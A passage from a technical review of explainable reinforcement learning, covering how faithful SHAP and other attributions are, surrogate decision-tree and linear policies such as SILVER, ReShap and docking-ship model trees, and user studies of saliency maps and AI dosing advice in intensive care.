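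Interactions between features cause errors in rankings too. Katakam trained classifiers on artificial data with 20 features, of which only five or six mattered. When the features' effects added up, SHAP's rankings had a correlation of 0.64 with the reference rankings. When the formulas multiplied features together, the correlation fell to 0.47. It also fell for integrated gradients, from 0.56 to 0.43, and for LIME, from 0.70 to 0.23. The share of SHAP's total score that went to useless features rose from 16% to 50%. However, the reference rankings are based only on the winning class's formula, while the labels depend on which class's formula gives the highest value. Attributions for a network that had learned the differences between classes perfectly could still disagree with the reference rankings, so some of the apparent errors may arise because those rankings leave out the other classes'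 formulas.

Xie and Al-Moubayed, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested size and direction separately. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the internal activity of GPT-2 Small, an early language model, into thousands of features. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these features whether a film review was positive, and used SHAP to explain the classifier. Then they strengthened each of 116 features inside the language model and measured how far its output shifted between "wonderful" and "awful".

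The size of a feature's average SHAP score had a correlation of 0.256 with the size of its effect. For direction, the correlation was −0.054, which is indistinguishable from zero. Averaging explains much of this contrast. In a linear classifier, the SHAP value of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j=w_j(x_j-\bar x_j)$$

where $w_j$ is its weight and $\bar x_j$ its average in the background data. Over many similar reviews, the positive and negative values nearly cancel, for the same reason that a policy's signed scores do. The sign that remains is mostly sampling noise. The classifier's weights, which involve no averaging, had a correlation of 0.410 with the direction of the effects.

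Scores for single reviews retained some information about the direction of the effects. Among features active in a review, their correlation with direction was 0.144, compared with −0.311 for the averaged scores. A correlation of 0.144 is still weak, perhaps partly because SHAP explained the classifier while the intervention changed the language model. Agreement between methods did not make their rankings reliable. With a small neural network as the classifier, the rankings from SHAP, integrated gradients and a simpler gradient method had correlations of 0.42 to 0.80 with each other, but none above 0.28 with the size of the measured effects.

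Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where a change in sentiment came from. When they added an emotional clause, the attributions distinguished the affected features from the others fairly well, scoring 0.792, where 0.5 is chance. When they deleted an emotional word, the score was 0.520. Attributions with this weakness would be a poor guide to decisions that depend on something being absent, such as a car driving on because no obstacle sensor is active.

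## Readable substitute policies: agreement, return and ease of reading

An attribution scores each feature without giving a rule for the decision. It may show that falling speed mattered most to a lander's decision without showing how fast the craft must fall before the engine fires. An alternative is to train and read a surrogate policy, which is a simpler model that imitates the network.

One common surrogate is a decision tree, which tests one reading at a time. *ReShap*, a paper on turning trained policies into readable ones, shows a tree that imitates a Lunar Lander agent. On one path, the tree fires the main engine if the vertical velocity is at most −0.1 and the angular velocity is at most 0.02. Logistic regression computes a weighted sum of the readings for each action and picks the action with the highest sum. Linear regression fits a single weighted sum and converts it into an action.

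Researchers judge a surrogate by its agreement with the original policy, by the return it earns when it controls the agent, and by how easily people can read it. Agreement is the share of states in which the surrogate picks the same action as the original.

### Finding decision boundaries with Shapley values

Li, Siddique and Cao introduced SILVER in 2025 for tasks with two actions. The name is short for "Shapley value-based interpretable policy via explanation regression". Qian and Zhao (2026), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, describe how it works:

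1. Record the states an agent visits and compute the Shapley values of all features in each one. In Cart Pole, each state becomes a list of four scores.
2. Sort these lists into two clusters by similarity, on the assumption that each cluster corresponds to one action.
3. Look for boundary points, meaning lists $X$ that are about equally far from the two cluster centres $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$:

$$\arg\min_X\Bigl|\,\lVert X-\mu_1\rVert^2-\lVert X-\mu_2\rVert^2\Bigr|$$

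4. Look up the states that produced these lists and fit a linear regression to them.

For one Cart Pole agent, the result was

$$f=-0.5x-0.687\dot x-1.09\theta-\dot\theta-0.018$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ is the pole's angle, and the dots mark their rates of change. The cart goes one way when $f$ is positive and the other way when it is negative.

The second step is the weak point because the clustering doesn't use the agent's actions. A lander may fire its main engine because it is falling fast or because it is close to the ground. These two reasons produce different Shapley values, so the same action can end up in two clusters.

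Qian and Zhao extended SILVER to games with more actions. They still use distances to find one boundary state for each pair of clusters, but they label that state with the action the original policy would take there. This corrects the labels but leaves very few states to learn from. *Ms. Pac-Man* has nine actions and therefore 36 pairs, and *RoadRunner*, a chase game with 18 actions, has 153.

*ReShap* drops the search for boundaries and instead trains the surrogate on every state the agent visits in 1,000 episodes, which for one *Ms. Pac-Man* agent meant 173,506 states. It also computes SHAP values as a separate explanation of the policy, but does not use them to train the surrogate. In Cart Pole, linear surrogates built with SILVER and with ReShap performed about equally well, so there is little evidence that Shapley values help to build a better surrogate.

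Both papers also define a characteristic function that averages action numbers when a policy outputs a single action. Beechey and colleagues had already objected that such an average is meaningless when the actions have no natural order.

### Returns in three games

*ReShap* compares three kinds of surrogate for agents trained with DQN, which learns Q-values, and with PPO and A2C, which train a policy network directly. The table gives each surrogate's return as a percentage of the original agent's.

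| Task and agent | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, DQN | about 100% | 87.1% | 41.9% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, PPO | about 100% | 74.1% | 64.3% |
| *RoadRunner*, DQN | 98.9% | 90.5% | about 0% |
| *RoadRunner*, PPO | 102.7% | 107.0% | about 0% |
| Lunar Lander, DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |
| Lunar Lander, PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| Lunar Lander, A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |

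The table leaves out the A2C agents for the two Atari games because each always took the same action. A tree with a single leaf copies such an agent perfectly, so its results are uninformative. Agreement is also less informative for any agent that strongly favours one action. It is therefore easier to interpret when compared with the agreement of a model that always picks the agent's most frequent action.

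Linear regression fails because it treats action numbers as quantities. In Lunar Lander, action 0 does nothing, and actions 1, 2 and 3 fire the left, main and right engines. In a worked example for the PPO agent, the craft is descending at 0.17 and the regression formula gives 2.02, which rounds to the main engine. If the craft were descending at 0.40 and nothing else changed, the formula would give 2.64, which rounds to the right engine, so a faster descent would switch off the engine that slows the craft down.

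Logistic regression avoids this because each action has its own weighted sum. Its advantage over the tree for two of the Lunar Lander agents may come from the shape of the decision boundaries. A weighted sum can represent a trade-off between height and speed directly, whereas a tree has to approximate it with many small steps.

### Why higher agreement can bring a lower return

For the DQN agent on Lunar Lander, the tree agrees with the original policy in 78.0% of states and logistic regression in 73.0%. Yet the tree earns less than half the agent's return, while logistic regression earns almost twice as much as the agent.

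Agreement counts how often the surrogate differs from the original, but the return depends on what each difference costs. A standard identity in reinforcement learning makes this precise. Let $J$ be the expected return from the start of an episode, $\pi$ the original policy and $\hat\pi$ the surrogate, both of which pick one action in each state. Then

$$J(\hat\pi)-J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Bigl[\sum_t\gamma^t\bigl(Q^\pi(s_t,\hat\pi(s_t))-V^\pi(s_t)\bigr)\Bigr]$$

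The term in the inner brackets is the advantage of the surrogate's action over the original's. It is zero when the two actions match and can be positive or negative when they differ. Firing a side engine unnecessarily for one frame subtracts 0.03 points for fuel, while missing a burn just before touchdown can turn a landing worth 100 points into a crash worth −100.

Suppose the original policy earns 80 points in a flight of 300 steps, without discounting. A tree that differs from it in 66 steps (22%) and loses two thirds of a point each time earns 36 points, or 45% of the original return. A logistic regression that differs in 81 steps (27%) and gains one point each time earns 161 points, or 201%. These numbers are invented, but they come close to the published result.

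The identity averages over the states that the surrogate visits, so rare errors can compound. A surrogate learns from the original agent's flights. If it tilts the craft slightly too far, it reaches a state that those flights rarely or never included, where its rules may be wrong, and the next error takes it further from the states it learned from. This drift doesn't show up in agreement measured on the original agent's flights.

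In the worst case, one error ruins the rest of the episode. If an error occurs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step until the first one, the expected number of ruined steps out of $T$ is at most

$$\frac{\varepsilon\,T(T+1)}{2}$$

With $\varepsilon=0.001$ and $T=300$, this is about 45 steps, or 15% of the episode. An image classifier with the same error rate would mislabel 0.3 of 300 pictures on average. Many errors in flight are recoverable, so the actual loss is usually smaller.

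Logistic regression's high score shows that it behaves differently from the DQN agent in ways that affect return, not that it is a faithful account of the agent. Good Lunar Lander agents score a little under 300, so an agent whose return could nearly double probably scored about 150 or less, well short of the 200 that counts as a solution. Someone trying to find out why this agent flies badly would be reading the rules of a policy that flies better.

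A low original return also makes percentage differences look larger. If the agent scored 50, the tree would score 23 and the logistic regression 99. That 76-point difference is smaller than the 200-point difference in reward between a safe landing and a crash.

*ReShap* treats return as the main measure and agreement as a secondary one, which is reasonable if the surrogate will replace the network. Agreement matters more if the surrogate is meant to explain the network, although even perfect agreement would not show that the two rely on the same readings.

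Qian and Zhao found similar mismatches in the Atari games. A logistic regression agreed with a *Ms. Pac-Man* agent in 82.9% of states but earned a low return, while a tree agreed with a *RoadRunner* agent in only 54.7% but outscored it.

### A study of whether people can follow the tree

*ReShap* also tested whether people can read a surrogate. Fifty participants saw a decision tree and four states from *Ms. Pac-Man*, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded accuracy and response times. Participants then rated their trust in the tree from 1 (would not rely on it at all) to 5 (would rely on it fully). The appendix shows these results only as charts, and the paper concludes that its surrogates preserve "human comprehensibility and trust".

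The design supports a narrower conclusion because participants predicted the tree's action, not the network's. If people read a tree correctly 95% of the time and the tree agrees with the network in 78% of states, they could be right about the network in as few as 73% of cases, since they may misread the tree only in states where it agrees with the network.

A person can also follow the tree without understanding the game. The surrogate's inputs are 16 unnamed numbers that an image-processing network extracts from the screen, so nobody can tell whether feature 12 responds to a ghost, a pellet or something else. The researchers used a language model to turn the rules into prose, but its explanation for one state only restates that feature 13 was above its threshold and features 7 and 11 were below theirs. An engineer can learn much more from a tree in Lunar Lander, where the readings have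 physical meanings.

The appendix says that the questions refer to ReShap's own tree, which begins by checking feature 13, but the questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12. These values fit the tree that Qian and Zhao built from 36 boundary states and tested on 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. In the second question, for example, feature 12 is 6,892.5, feature 4 is 765.0 and feature 2 is 6,187.5, all below that tree's thresholds, which leads to action 7. The 50 participants therefore probably read the older tree, and their results may not apply to the one that ReShap trained on all visited states.

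No group received only SHAP values, so the study can't show whether a tree is easier to understand than an attribution.

### Linear model trees that imitate a docking ship

The surrogates above choose from a short list of actions, but many robots need continuous commands. A linear model tree provides these by placing a linear formula in each leaf. *Approximating a deep reinforcement learning docking agent using linear model trees* (Gjærum, Rørvik and Lekkas, 2022) uses one to imitate a network that docks a simulated ship in Trondheim harbour from up to 400 metres away. The network receives nine readings, including the ship's position relative to the berth, its speed and the distance to the nearest obstacle. It sets the force of three thrusters and the angle of two of them.

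The researchers built the tree in several rounds. After each round, they let the tree steer the ship and added states from its failed runs to the training data. This directly addresses compounding errors, because the tree learns what the network would do in situations that the tree's own mistakes create. The chosen tree had 681 leaves and hit an obstacle about 3% more often than the network.

*Explaining a Deep Reinforcement Learning Docking Agent Using Linear Model Trees* (Gjærum, Strümke and colleagues, 2022) improved on this by making the tree split in a fixed order, first on the ship's position and heading relative to the berth, then on obstacles and finally on speeds. The table gives the average error for the five commands, as a percentage of each command's range. The 681-leaf tree was tested on different runs, so its errors are only roughly comparable.

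| Tree | Leaves | Depth of the deepest leaf | Average error across the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tree | 681 | 15 | 7.6–9.3% |
| Later tree, free order | 467 | 16 | 3.8–7.8% |
| Later tree, fixed order | 312 | 12 | 1.3–2.1% |
| Later tree, fixed order | 100 | 11 | 1.8–2.7% |

Even the 100-leaf tree is more accurate than the larger trees built without a fixed order. But small average errors did not guarantee a safe docking. From one starting point near the harbour limits, the network docked successfully but all three later trees failed.

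Like agreement, average error is a poor measure of how much the errors matter. An error in a thruster's angle has no effect when its force is zero, but small errors in several thrusters can add up to a large error in the total force on the ship.

To get attributions from the tree, the researchers use the formula in the leaf that the current state reaches. If feature $i$ has the value $x_i$ and the weight $w_i$, its score is

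$$I_i=\frac{w_ix_i}{\sum_j|w_jx_j|}$$

This formula leaves out the questions that led to the leaf. If a tree reverses the thrusters at full power whenever the quay is less than ten metres away, that leaf may contain only a constant. The formula then can't assign any scores, even though the distance to the quay determined the command. Gjærum and colleagues acknowledge this problem.

The scores also use zero as their baseline. Suppose a leaf adds 0.2 kilonewtons of force for every metre between the ship and the berth. At the berth, the distance is zero and so is its score. SHAP would instead compare the ship with a set of background states. If their average distance is 100 metres, the same formula gives the distance a SHAP score of −20 kilonewtons at the berth.

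This difference may have affected a published example, in which most of the credit in the first tree went to the direction and distance of the nearest obstacle after the ship reached the berth. Gjærum and colleagues defend this result by pointing out that those readings were still changing while the position relative to the berth was nearly constant. But the formula divides the current command and doesn't explain changes in it, and a position close to zero gets little credit whatever its role.

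### Linear model trees compared with SHAP and LIME

*Explainable AI methods on a deep reinforcement learning agent for automatic docking* (Løver, Gjærum and Lekkas, 2021) applies KernelSHAP, LIME and linear model trees to a docking agent and discusses how well each method suits it. In a master's thesis on a path-following agent, Carbone found that a linear model tree's attributions looked comparable to SHAP's. Similar attributions are weak evidence of accuracy, since both methods could be wrong. In a doctoral thesis, Gjærum (2023) notes that a tree's explanations are valid only to the extent that the tree resembles the network.

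The argument for the tree is stronger on speed. Gjærum and colleagues consider SHAP too slow to explain a robot's commands while it is moving, and in the experiments by Engelhardt and colleagues, KernelSHAP could take several seconds per state. The 312-leaf tree needs at most 12 comparisons and one weighted sum for each command. Its advantage is smaller over faster attribution methods. In the benchmark by Xiong and colleagues, LIME and the gradient methods took less than 0.15 seconds per explanation on Lunar Lander. The tree also has to be built first, which took 118 seconds for 50 leaves with fixed ordering and 171 seconds without it.

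### How size affects agreement, return and reading

A larger tree can copy more of a policy's behaviour but is harder to read as a whole. Carbone found that deeper trees imitated the path-following agent better but were less transparent. Even the 100-leaf docking tree contains 4,500 coefficients, since each leaf has five formulas, each with eight weights and a constant. Gjærum and colleagues consider all their trees too large to understand as a whole. An engineer can still follow the path for one state, so size is less of an obstacle to explaining a single command than to explaining the entire policy.

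The trade-off isn't strict, since knowledge of the task made the docking trees both smaller and more accurate. Pruning, which removes branches that contribute little, can also help. Green and Sheppard (2024) found in *On the Performance and Robustness of Linear Model U-Trees in Mimic Learning* that pruning a finished tree brought its Q-value estimates closer to the original agent's. Limiting the tree's growth from the start had mixed or negligible effects on performance.

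Another way to make a tree smaller is to let each question combine several readings. *Iterative Oblique Decision Trees Deliver Explainable RL Models* (2023) explores such "oblique" trees as shallow surrogates for agents in classic control tasks. SILVER's formula for Cart Pole could be one such question, replacing many about position, angle and speed, but a reader would have to weigh four readings at once. Logistic regression has the same drawback. For Lunar Lander it has only 36 coefficients, but predicting one action by hand takes 32 multiplications and a comparison of four sums.

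Published scores sometimes come from a different tree than the one printed. *ReShap* prints its trees cut to a depth of three, or at most eight leaves, but measures agreement and return on the full trees. The near-perfect return in *Ms. Pac-Man* therefore doesn't show that eight readable rules are enough to play the game as well as the network. The shortened trees need their own scores for agreement and return.

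## What experiments with participants show about understanding

A short tree or a list of scores may look readable without helping anyone understand the agent. Testing whether it helps requires an experiment with people, which researchers seldom run. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of 74 papers on explainable reinforcement learning, only 16 of which included a user study. The studies that tested attributions mostly showed participants saliency maps of games.

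### Spotting an overfit agent

In their paper on Atari agents, Greydanus and colleagues tested whether saliency maps help people find a planted fault. They added "hint pixels" to the top of the Breakout screen, whose brightness revealed the move an expert agent would most likely make. They then trained two agents to copy the expert's moves, one with these hints and a control with random values in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two agents apart by watching them play.

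They then showed videos of both agents to 31 students, first without saliency maps and then with them, and asked which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Video alone | Video with saliency map |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent (correct) | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, and 67.7% of the students named the hint pixels as the overfit agent's main source of information. Without the maps, the same share had named the ball.

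No group watched the videos twice without maps, so some of the improvement may come from the second viewing. The fault was also easy to recognise once a map highlighted it, because a row of pixels above the playing area has no use in Breakout. The Pong agents' reliance on the opponent's paddle would be much harder to detect from a map, because any sensible player would watch the paddle too.

### Describing an agent and predicting its moves

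*Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019) compared saliency maps with reward bars in a simple strategy game built for the study, in which an agent repeatedly chooses which quarter of a map to attack. The researchers made the saliency maps by altering objects, for example by turning a friend into an enemy. The reward bars split the agent's predicted return into six sources, such as damage to enemy forts and damage to friendly ones. None of the 124 participants were computer science students or had ever taken an AI course. One group saw saliency maps, another saw reward bars, a third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

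At each of 14 decision points, participants predicted the agent's target, then saw what it attacked, along with their group's explanation. At the end, they described how the agent made its decisions, and the researchers scored the descriptions against a list of basic concepts.

People who saw both reward bars and saliency maps wrote significantly better descriptions than people who saw neither (p = 0.005). Reward bars had a significant effect when the researchers compared everyone who saw them with everyone who didn't (p = 0.012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.086).

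The reward bars also exposed a fault in the agent. During training, it had sometimes attacked its own side at random, and its value estimates still included penalties for doing so, although the trained agent avoided such attacks whenever it had another option. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. The maps' main advantage seemed to be showing how the agent changed its behaviour when it was about to die. Of the 15 people who mentioned this, 10 had seen maps, but chance alone would give seven or eight, since about half of all participants saw maps.

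The accuracy of the predictions, however, varied widely from one decision to the next, and no group improved over time. When the agent made a choice that people found counterintuitive, such as attacking neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, no group beat random guessing. At three decision points, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. People with both explanations also ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. Some complained that they had too much to take in.

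The group that described the agent best was sometimes the worst at predicting its actions. The test was demanding because participants made each prediction before seeing the explanation for that state. It measured what they had learned from earlier explanations rather than whether a map clarifies the decision it explains.

Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, also found that saliency maps were no more helpful overall than plain screenshots for predicting Pac-Man's moves, although their 40 participants could match the maps to the game scenes they came from.

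### Chess puzzles with highlighted pieces

Saliency maps had a larger effect on chess players. In *Explain Your Move*, the paper that introduced SARFA, Puri and colleagues gave 15 puzzles to 40 competent club players with Elo ratings of 1600 to 2000. Each puzzle appeared either without a map or with one made by one of three methods. The maps explained the move chosen by Stockfish, a chess program. Each method scored a piece by removing it from the board and measuring how Stockfish's evaluations changed.

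| Map shown | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Noise sensitivity (Greydanus and colleagues) | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Drop in the chosen move's Q-value (Iyer and colleagues) | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

This is one of the few studies to compare attribution methods directly on people. Players did worse with maps from two of the three methods than with no map. Puri and colleagues observed that noise sensitivity often confused players by highlighting pieces unrelated to the tactic. For example, it can highlight White's queen even when the queen plays no part in the winning idea.

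The paper gives no significance tests. If each player attempted all 15 puzzles and the four versions were equally common, each row is based on about 150 answers. SARFA's lead of 16 percentage points over no map would then be nearly three standard errors, although answers from the same player are not independent. The text describes the maps in the last row as marginally better than none, but the table shows that they cut the success rate by more than half, so either the text or the table must be wrong.

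Solving a puzzle is also different from understanding the agent. Stockfish usually finds the winning move, so a map of the pieces that influenced that move gives players a hint, which a chess teacher could give without a program. The version of Stockfish in the study chose moves by searching ahead with a hand-designed evaluation, not with a policy learned from rewards. To test whether the maps help players understand the program, a study would need to show them positions where it makes mistakes and ask them to work out why.

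### Why agreement with experts measures plausibility

Puri and colleagues also compared the maps with expert opinion. Three players rated above 2200 marked the pieces important for the correct move in 100 puzzles, and the researchers kept the pieces a majority had marked. SARFA matched these choices better than the other two methods. Its AUC (area under the curve) was 0.92, which means it scores a piece the experts marked higher than an unmarked one about 92% of the time. The AUC stayed the same when the researchers removed a random piece that the experts had considered unimportant.

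*Free-Lunch Saliency via Attention in Atari Agents* (2019) uses a similar standard, comparing saliency maps with recordings of where human players looked in six Atari games.

Neither comparison tests faithfulness. Suppose two chess programs play the same winning bishop move, one because it has calculated the trap the move sets, and the other because it has learned to move the bishop whenever a certain pawn stands on a certain square. The experts' marks describe the position, so they are the same for both programs. A faithful map of the second program would highlight the pawn and score badly, while a map copied from the experts' marks would score perfectly without using any information about either program.

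Agreement with experts is indirect evidence of which pieces a program uses if the program can hardly play well without using the pieces that matter. That may often be true in chess, but it assumes what the comparison was supposed to establish. It is false for the overfit Breakout agent, which played well by using pixels that no human player would consider.

Xiong and colleagues worry that relying too much on human judgement could reward explanations for being persuasive, since people tend to favour simple ones. This is one of their reasons for restricting XRL-Bench to computed tests.

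Gyevnar and Towers have the opposite concern, that researchers routinely evaluate explanations without consulting the people they are meant for. On this view, even a perfectly faithful map fails if nobody can use it. Both sides are right about what the other's tests leave out. Computed tests can first eliminate maps that misdescribe the policy, and experiments with participants can then show which of the remaining maps people can use. Running only the experiments risks choosing a misleading map that people like.

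### Adding saliency maps to video summaries

A person judging a whole policy can't look at a saliency map for every state, so someone has to choose which states to show. Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, tested how much this choice matters compared with adding saliency maps. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards. One learned from the normal game score, one earned rewards only for eating power pills, and one received an extra penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

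The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short video summaries of these agents. Half saw clips around randomly chosen moments. The rest saw clips around important and varied moments, where a moment was important if the best action's Q-value was much higher than the second-best's. Within each half, some participants also saw a green saliency map over the video. Layer-wise relevance propagation produced these maps by passing the chosen action's Q-value back through the network and dividing it among the pixels.

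Participants had to pick the objects that mattered most to each agent and describe its strategy. They also compared the agents in pairs and chose which one should play on their behalf, with a bonus of 10 cents for each correct answer. The researchers used this choice to measure trust because it shows whether people rely on the more trustworthy agent.

| Clips | Saliency map | Score for picking objects | Better agent chosen | Satisfaction (1–5) |
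|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 1.50 | 54% | 3.17 |
| Random | Yes | 0.73 | 65% | 3.12 |
| Important | No | 2.50 | 70% | 3.63 |
| Important | Yes | 2.55 | 71% | 3.52 |

The satisfaction ratings are those given after the first task. Guessing would pick the better agent half the time.

Showing important moments instead of random clips helped participants more than adding maps. It significantly improved the object scores with and without maps, and it improved the choice of agent when there were no maps (p = 0.014). Adding maps did not significantly improve any measure. Its effect was closest to significant for choosing an agent after random clips (p = 0.062) and for describing strategies after important ones, where the average score rose from 1.50 to 2.13 (p = 0.088). The descriptions improved mainly because participants noticed that the agents used information from the area around Pac-Man.

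The maps may even have done harm in the condition with random clips, where the object score was half as high with maps as without. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the score, and reported p = 0.965. Testing whether maps lowered the score would give a p-value of about 0.035 on the same data. This is one of several comparisons, so the result could be a coincidence, but "no significant improvement" understates it.

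Many participants apparently ignored the maps. On average, fewer than a third of the reasons they gave in the first task mentioned the green highlights, and the share was even lower when they compared agents. In a shorter account of the study, Huber, Weitz and colleagues suggest that maps are hard to follow in a moving video and that non-experts don't know how to read them. One participant was unsure whether it was better for an AI to look around the board or to concentrate on a small area. The researchers point out that a highlight in a photograph only has to show which object led to the label, whereas someone watching an agent must also work out how the highlighted area affects its long-term behaviour.

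Training might help people use the maps. Among the 17 participants with advanced AI experience who compared agents, those who saw important clips with maps averaged 2.5 correct choices out of 3, compared with 1.6 for those who saw the clips alone. But these groups had only four and five members, far too few to draw a conclusion.

### Recognising an agent's goal

In October 2025, Towers and colleagues published a harder test of whether people can identify an agent's goal. They trained four *Ms. Pac-Man* agents, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for staying alive, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. Each of 100 participants saw four types of explanation and answered four questions about each type by choosing one of the four goals.

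| Explanation | Correct goal | Self-rated understanding (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment from training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Text and chart of expected future rewards | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| SARFA saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With 400 answers in each row, the standard error for guessing is about 2 percentage points, so SARFA's result is indistinguishable from chance. But the errors were systematic. For each of the four goals, the most common answer to a SARFA map was wrong. For example, when the agent was trying to lose a life, people most often thought it was trying to eat dots. They probably chose the goal for which they themselves would watch the highlighted objects.

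Participants were also overconfident. They felt confident or very confident in 188 of their 400 answers about SARFA maps, but only 24% of those answers were correct.

A SARFA map concerns the next action, while a goal covers the whole game, and agents with different goals may react to the same ghost, so these results do not show that SARFA's maps are unfaithful. The two explanations about the future did best, as the researchers expected, but most of the lead that the chart of future rewards had over guessing came from the agent that was trying to lose a life, because only that agent expected negative rewards. SARFA led one of the earlier insertion tests on Pac-Man, so a method can do well on a computed test of one action and still leave viewers unsure of the agent's goal.

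The study had no group that tried to name the goals without an explanation. It also lacked attention checks after the opening questions, and several participants said that the task or the explanations confused them.

### What people say and what they can do

In the same study, the video led to nearly twice as many correct answers as the sentence about the next action. People rated their understanding almost equally after both (3.56 for the video and 3.50 for the sentence), so a questionnaire alone would not have revealed the difference.

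In *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024) found a sharper conflict between participants' opinions and their performance. The agent was a simulated car on a three-lane highway, and its policy was a small decision tree. Each of 231 participants saw this policy as a tree, plain text, simplified text or program code. All four formats contained the same rules, so they were equally faithful, and any difference in understanding had to come from the presentation or the participants.

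Participants watched four short videos and predicted the car's next moves, first without an explanation and then with one. They also rated their confidence in each answer. The researchers combined the results into a score:

$$\text{score}=\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{a,i}\,\delta_{a,i}-\sum_{i=1}^{4}c_{b,i}\,\delta_{b,i}$$

Here $\delta$ is +1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one, $c$ is the confidence on a scale from 0.2 to 1, and $a$ and $b$ stand for after and before the explanation. Someone who moves from a wrong answer with confidence 0.6 to a correct one with confidence 0.8 gains 1.4 points. The formula therefore penalises confident mistakes, which a count of correct answers does not.

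After adjusting for their earlier predictions, people given the tree answered 1.1 to 1.3 more of the four questions correctly than people given either kind of text. They also gained about 2.5 points more on the combined score than people given simplified text. Yet participants rated the simplified text significantly more useful than the tree. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the formats.

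The tree's advantage over simplified text was smaller among people with little background in computer science. Some participants first watched the car crash, which worsened their attitude towards the car but did not significantly affect how well they used the explanation.

Gyevnar and Towers had such conflicts in mind when they argued for objective measures in January 2025. They want researchers to test actionability, meaning whether an explanation changes what people do. They argue that questionnaire answers can depend on how the questions are worded and who takes part. They also criticise researchers for declaring an explanation successful based on ratings, without testing it with its intended users and for its intended purpose. They would still collect opinions, because these show what people prefer, and people may not use a tool they dislike.

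Objective tests have problems of their own. A test that asks people to predict the next action can't fairly include an explanation that names the action. A team's score may rise for reasons unrelated to the explanation. Response times are easy to record but very noisy. In the goal experiment, they did not differ clearly between right and wrong answers for three of the four types of explanation. The task must also match the purpose. The chess study measured whether people could solve puzzles, and the Breakout study measured whether they could find a fault, so success in one does not predict success in the other.

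### The missing experiments on SHAP

None of these experiments showed people SHAP values for a policy, as recent studies with participants have concentrated on other kinds of explanation. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* randomly assigned 37 people to receive explanations and 33 to receive none. In *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2025) tested sentences that describe how different sources of reward influenced an agent's choice. Participants who read these sentences predicted the agent's actions better than people who received other standard explanations, and rated the sentences as more useful and satisfying. *ReShap* computes SHAP values, but its participants read a decision tree.

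Experiments with SHAP plots of a policy are scarce, and few if any compare SHAP with another attribution method on the same participants. The results for saliency maps may not apply to SHAP plots. A SHAP chart for Lunar Lander labels each reading and shows whether it raised or lowered the main engine's probability, which is more specific than a bright patch on a saliency map. But readers also need to know that the scores are measured from an average over background states, and a typical bar chart doesn't make this clear to a novice.

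A fair comparison would show four groups of participants the same states in the same style of chart. One group would see SHAP scores, one would see integrated gradients scores, one would see SHAP scores shuffled among the features, and one would see no scores. Everyone would then predict the policy's actions in new states. The shuffled scores would serve the same purpose as the empty explanations in the pension experiment. If people predicted equally well with real and shuffled scores, the real scores would not be helping them, even if they liked the chart.

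## What domain experts gain from attributions in practice

Doctors and engineers can compare an attribution with what they already know about the task, which may help them reject bad advice or find a fault in a policy. Several experiments have tested whether explanations help doctors decide when to follow advice. The evidence on finding faults comes mainly from case studies, and in some of these only the researchers read the attribution plots.

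### Intensive-care doctors prescribing with AI advice

The experiments closest to reinforcement learning concern sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Doctors treat it with intravenous fluid and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but nobody knows the best doses for an individual patient. The AI Clinician, a reinforcement-learning system trained on the hospital records of 17,083 patients, recommends doses of both. It assigns each patient to one of 750 groups with similar readings, treats the group as the state, and recommends whichever of 25 dose combinations has the highest Q-value.

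In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe both drugs for the next hour. Each doctor worked through 4 practice cases and 12 test cases on a computer. In some cases they saw only the patient's data. In others they also saw the doses other doctors had given to similar patients, the AI Clinician's doses, or the AI Clinician's doses with a list of the five most important features. Different doctors saw the same patient with different information, so the researchers could measure how far each kind of information shifted the prescriptions.

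| Information added to the patient's data | Average shift in fluid dose | Average shift in vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|
| Other doctors' doses | 70 ml/h | 0.04 mcg/kg/min |
| AI doses | 90 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |
| AI doses with explanation | 85 ml/h | 0.05 mcg/kg/min |

The AI's advice changed prescriptions significantly, but adding the explanation made no substantial difference. The shifts are measured by size regardless of direction, so chance differences between groups of doctors inflate all of them. This matters less when comparing the shifts of 90 and 85, since chance inflates both. Doctors rated the explanations' usefulness low, at about 2 out of 5, and their ratings did not correlate with how closely they followed the explained advice.

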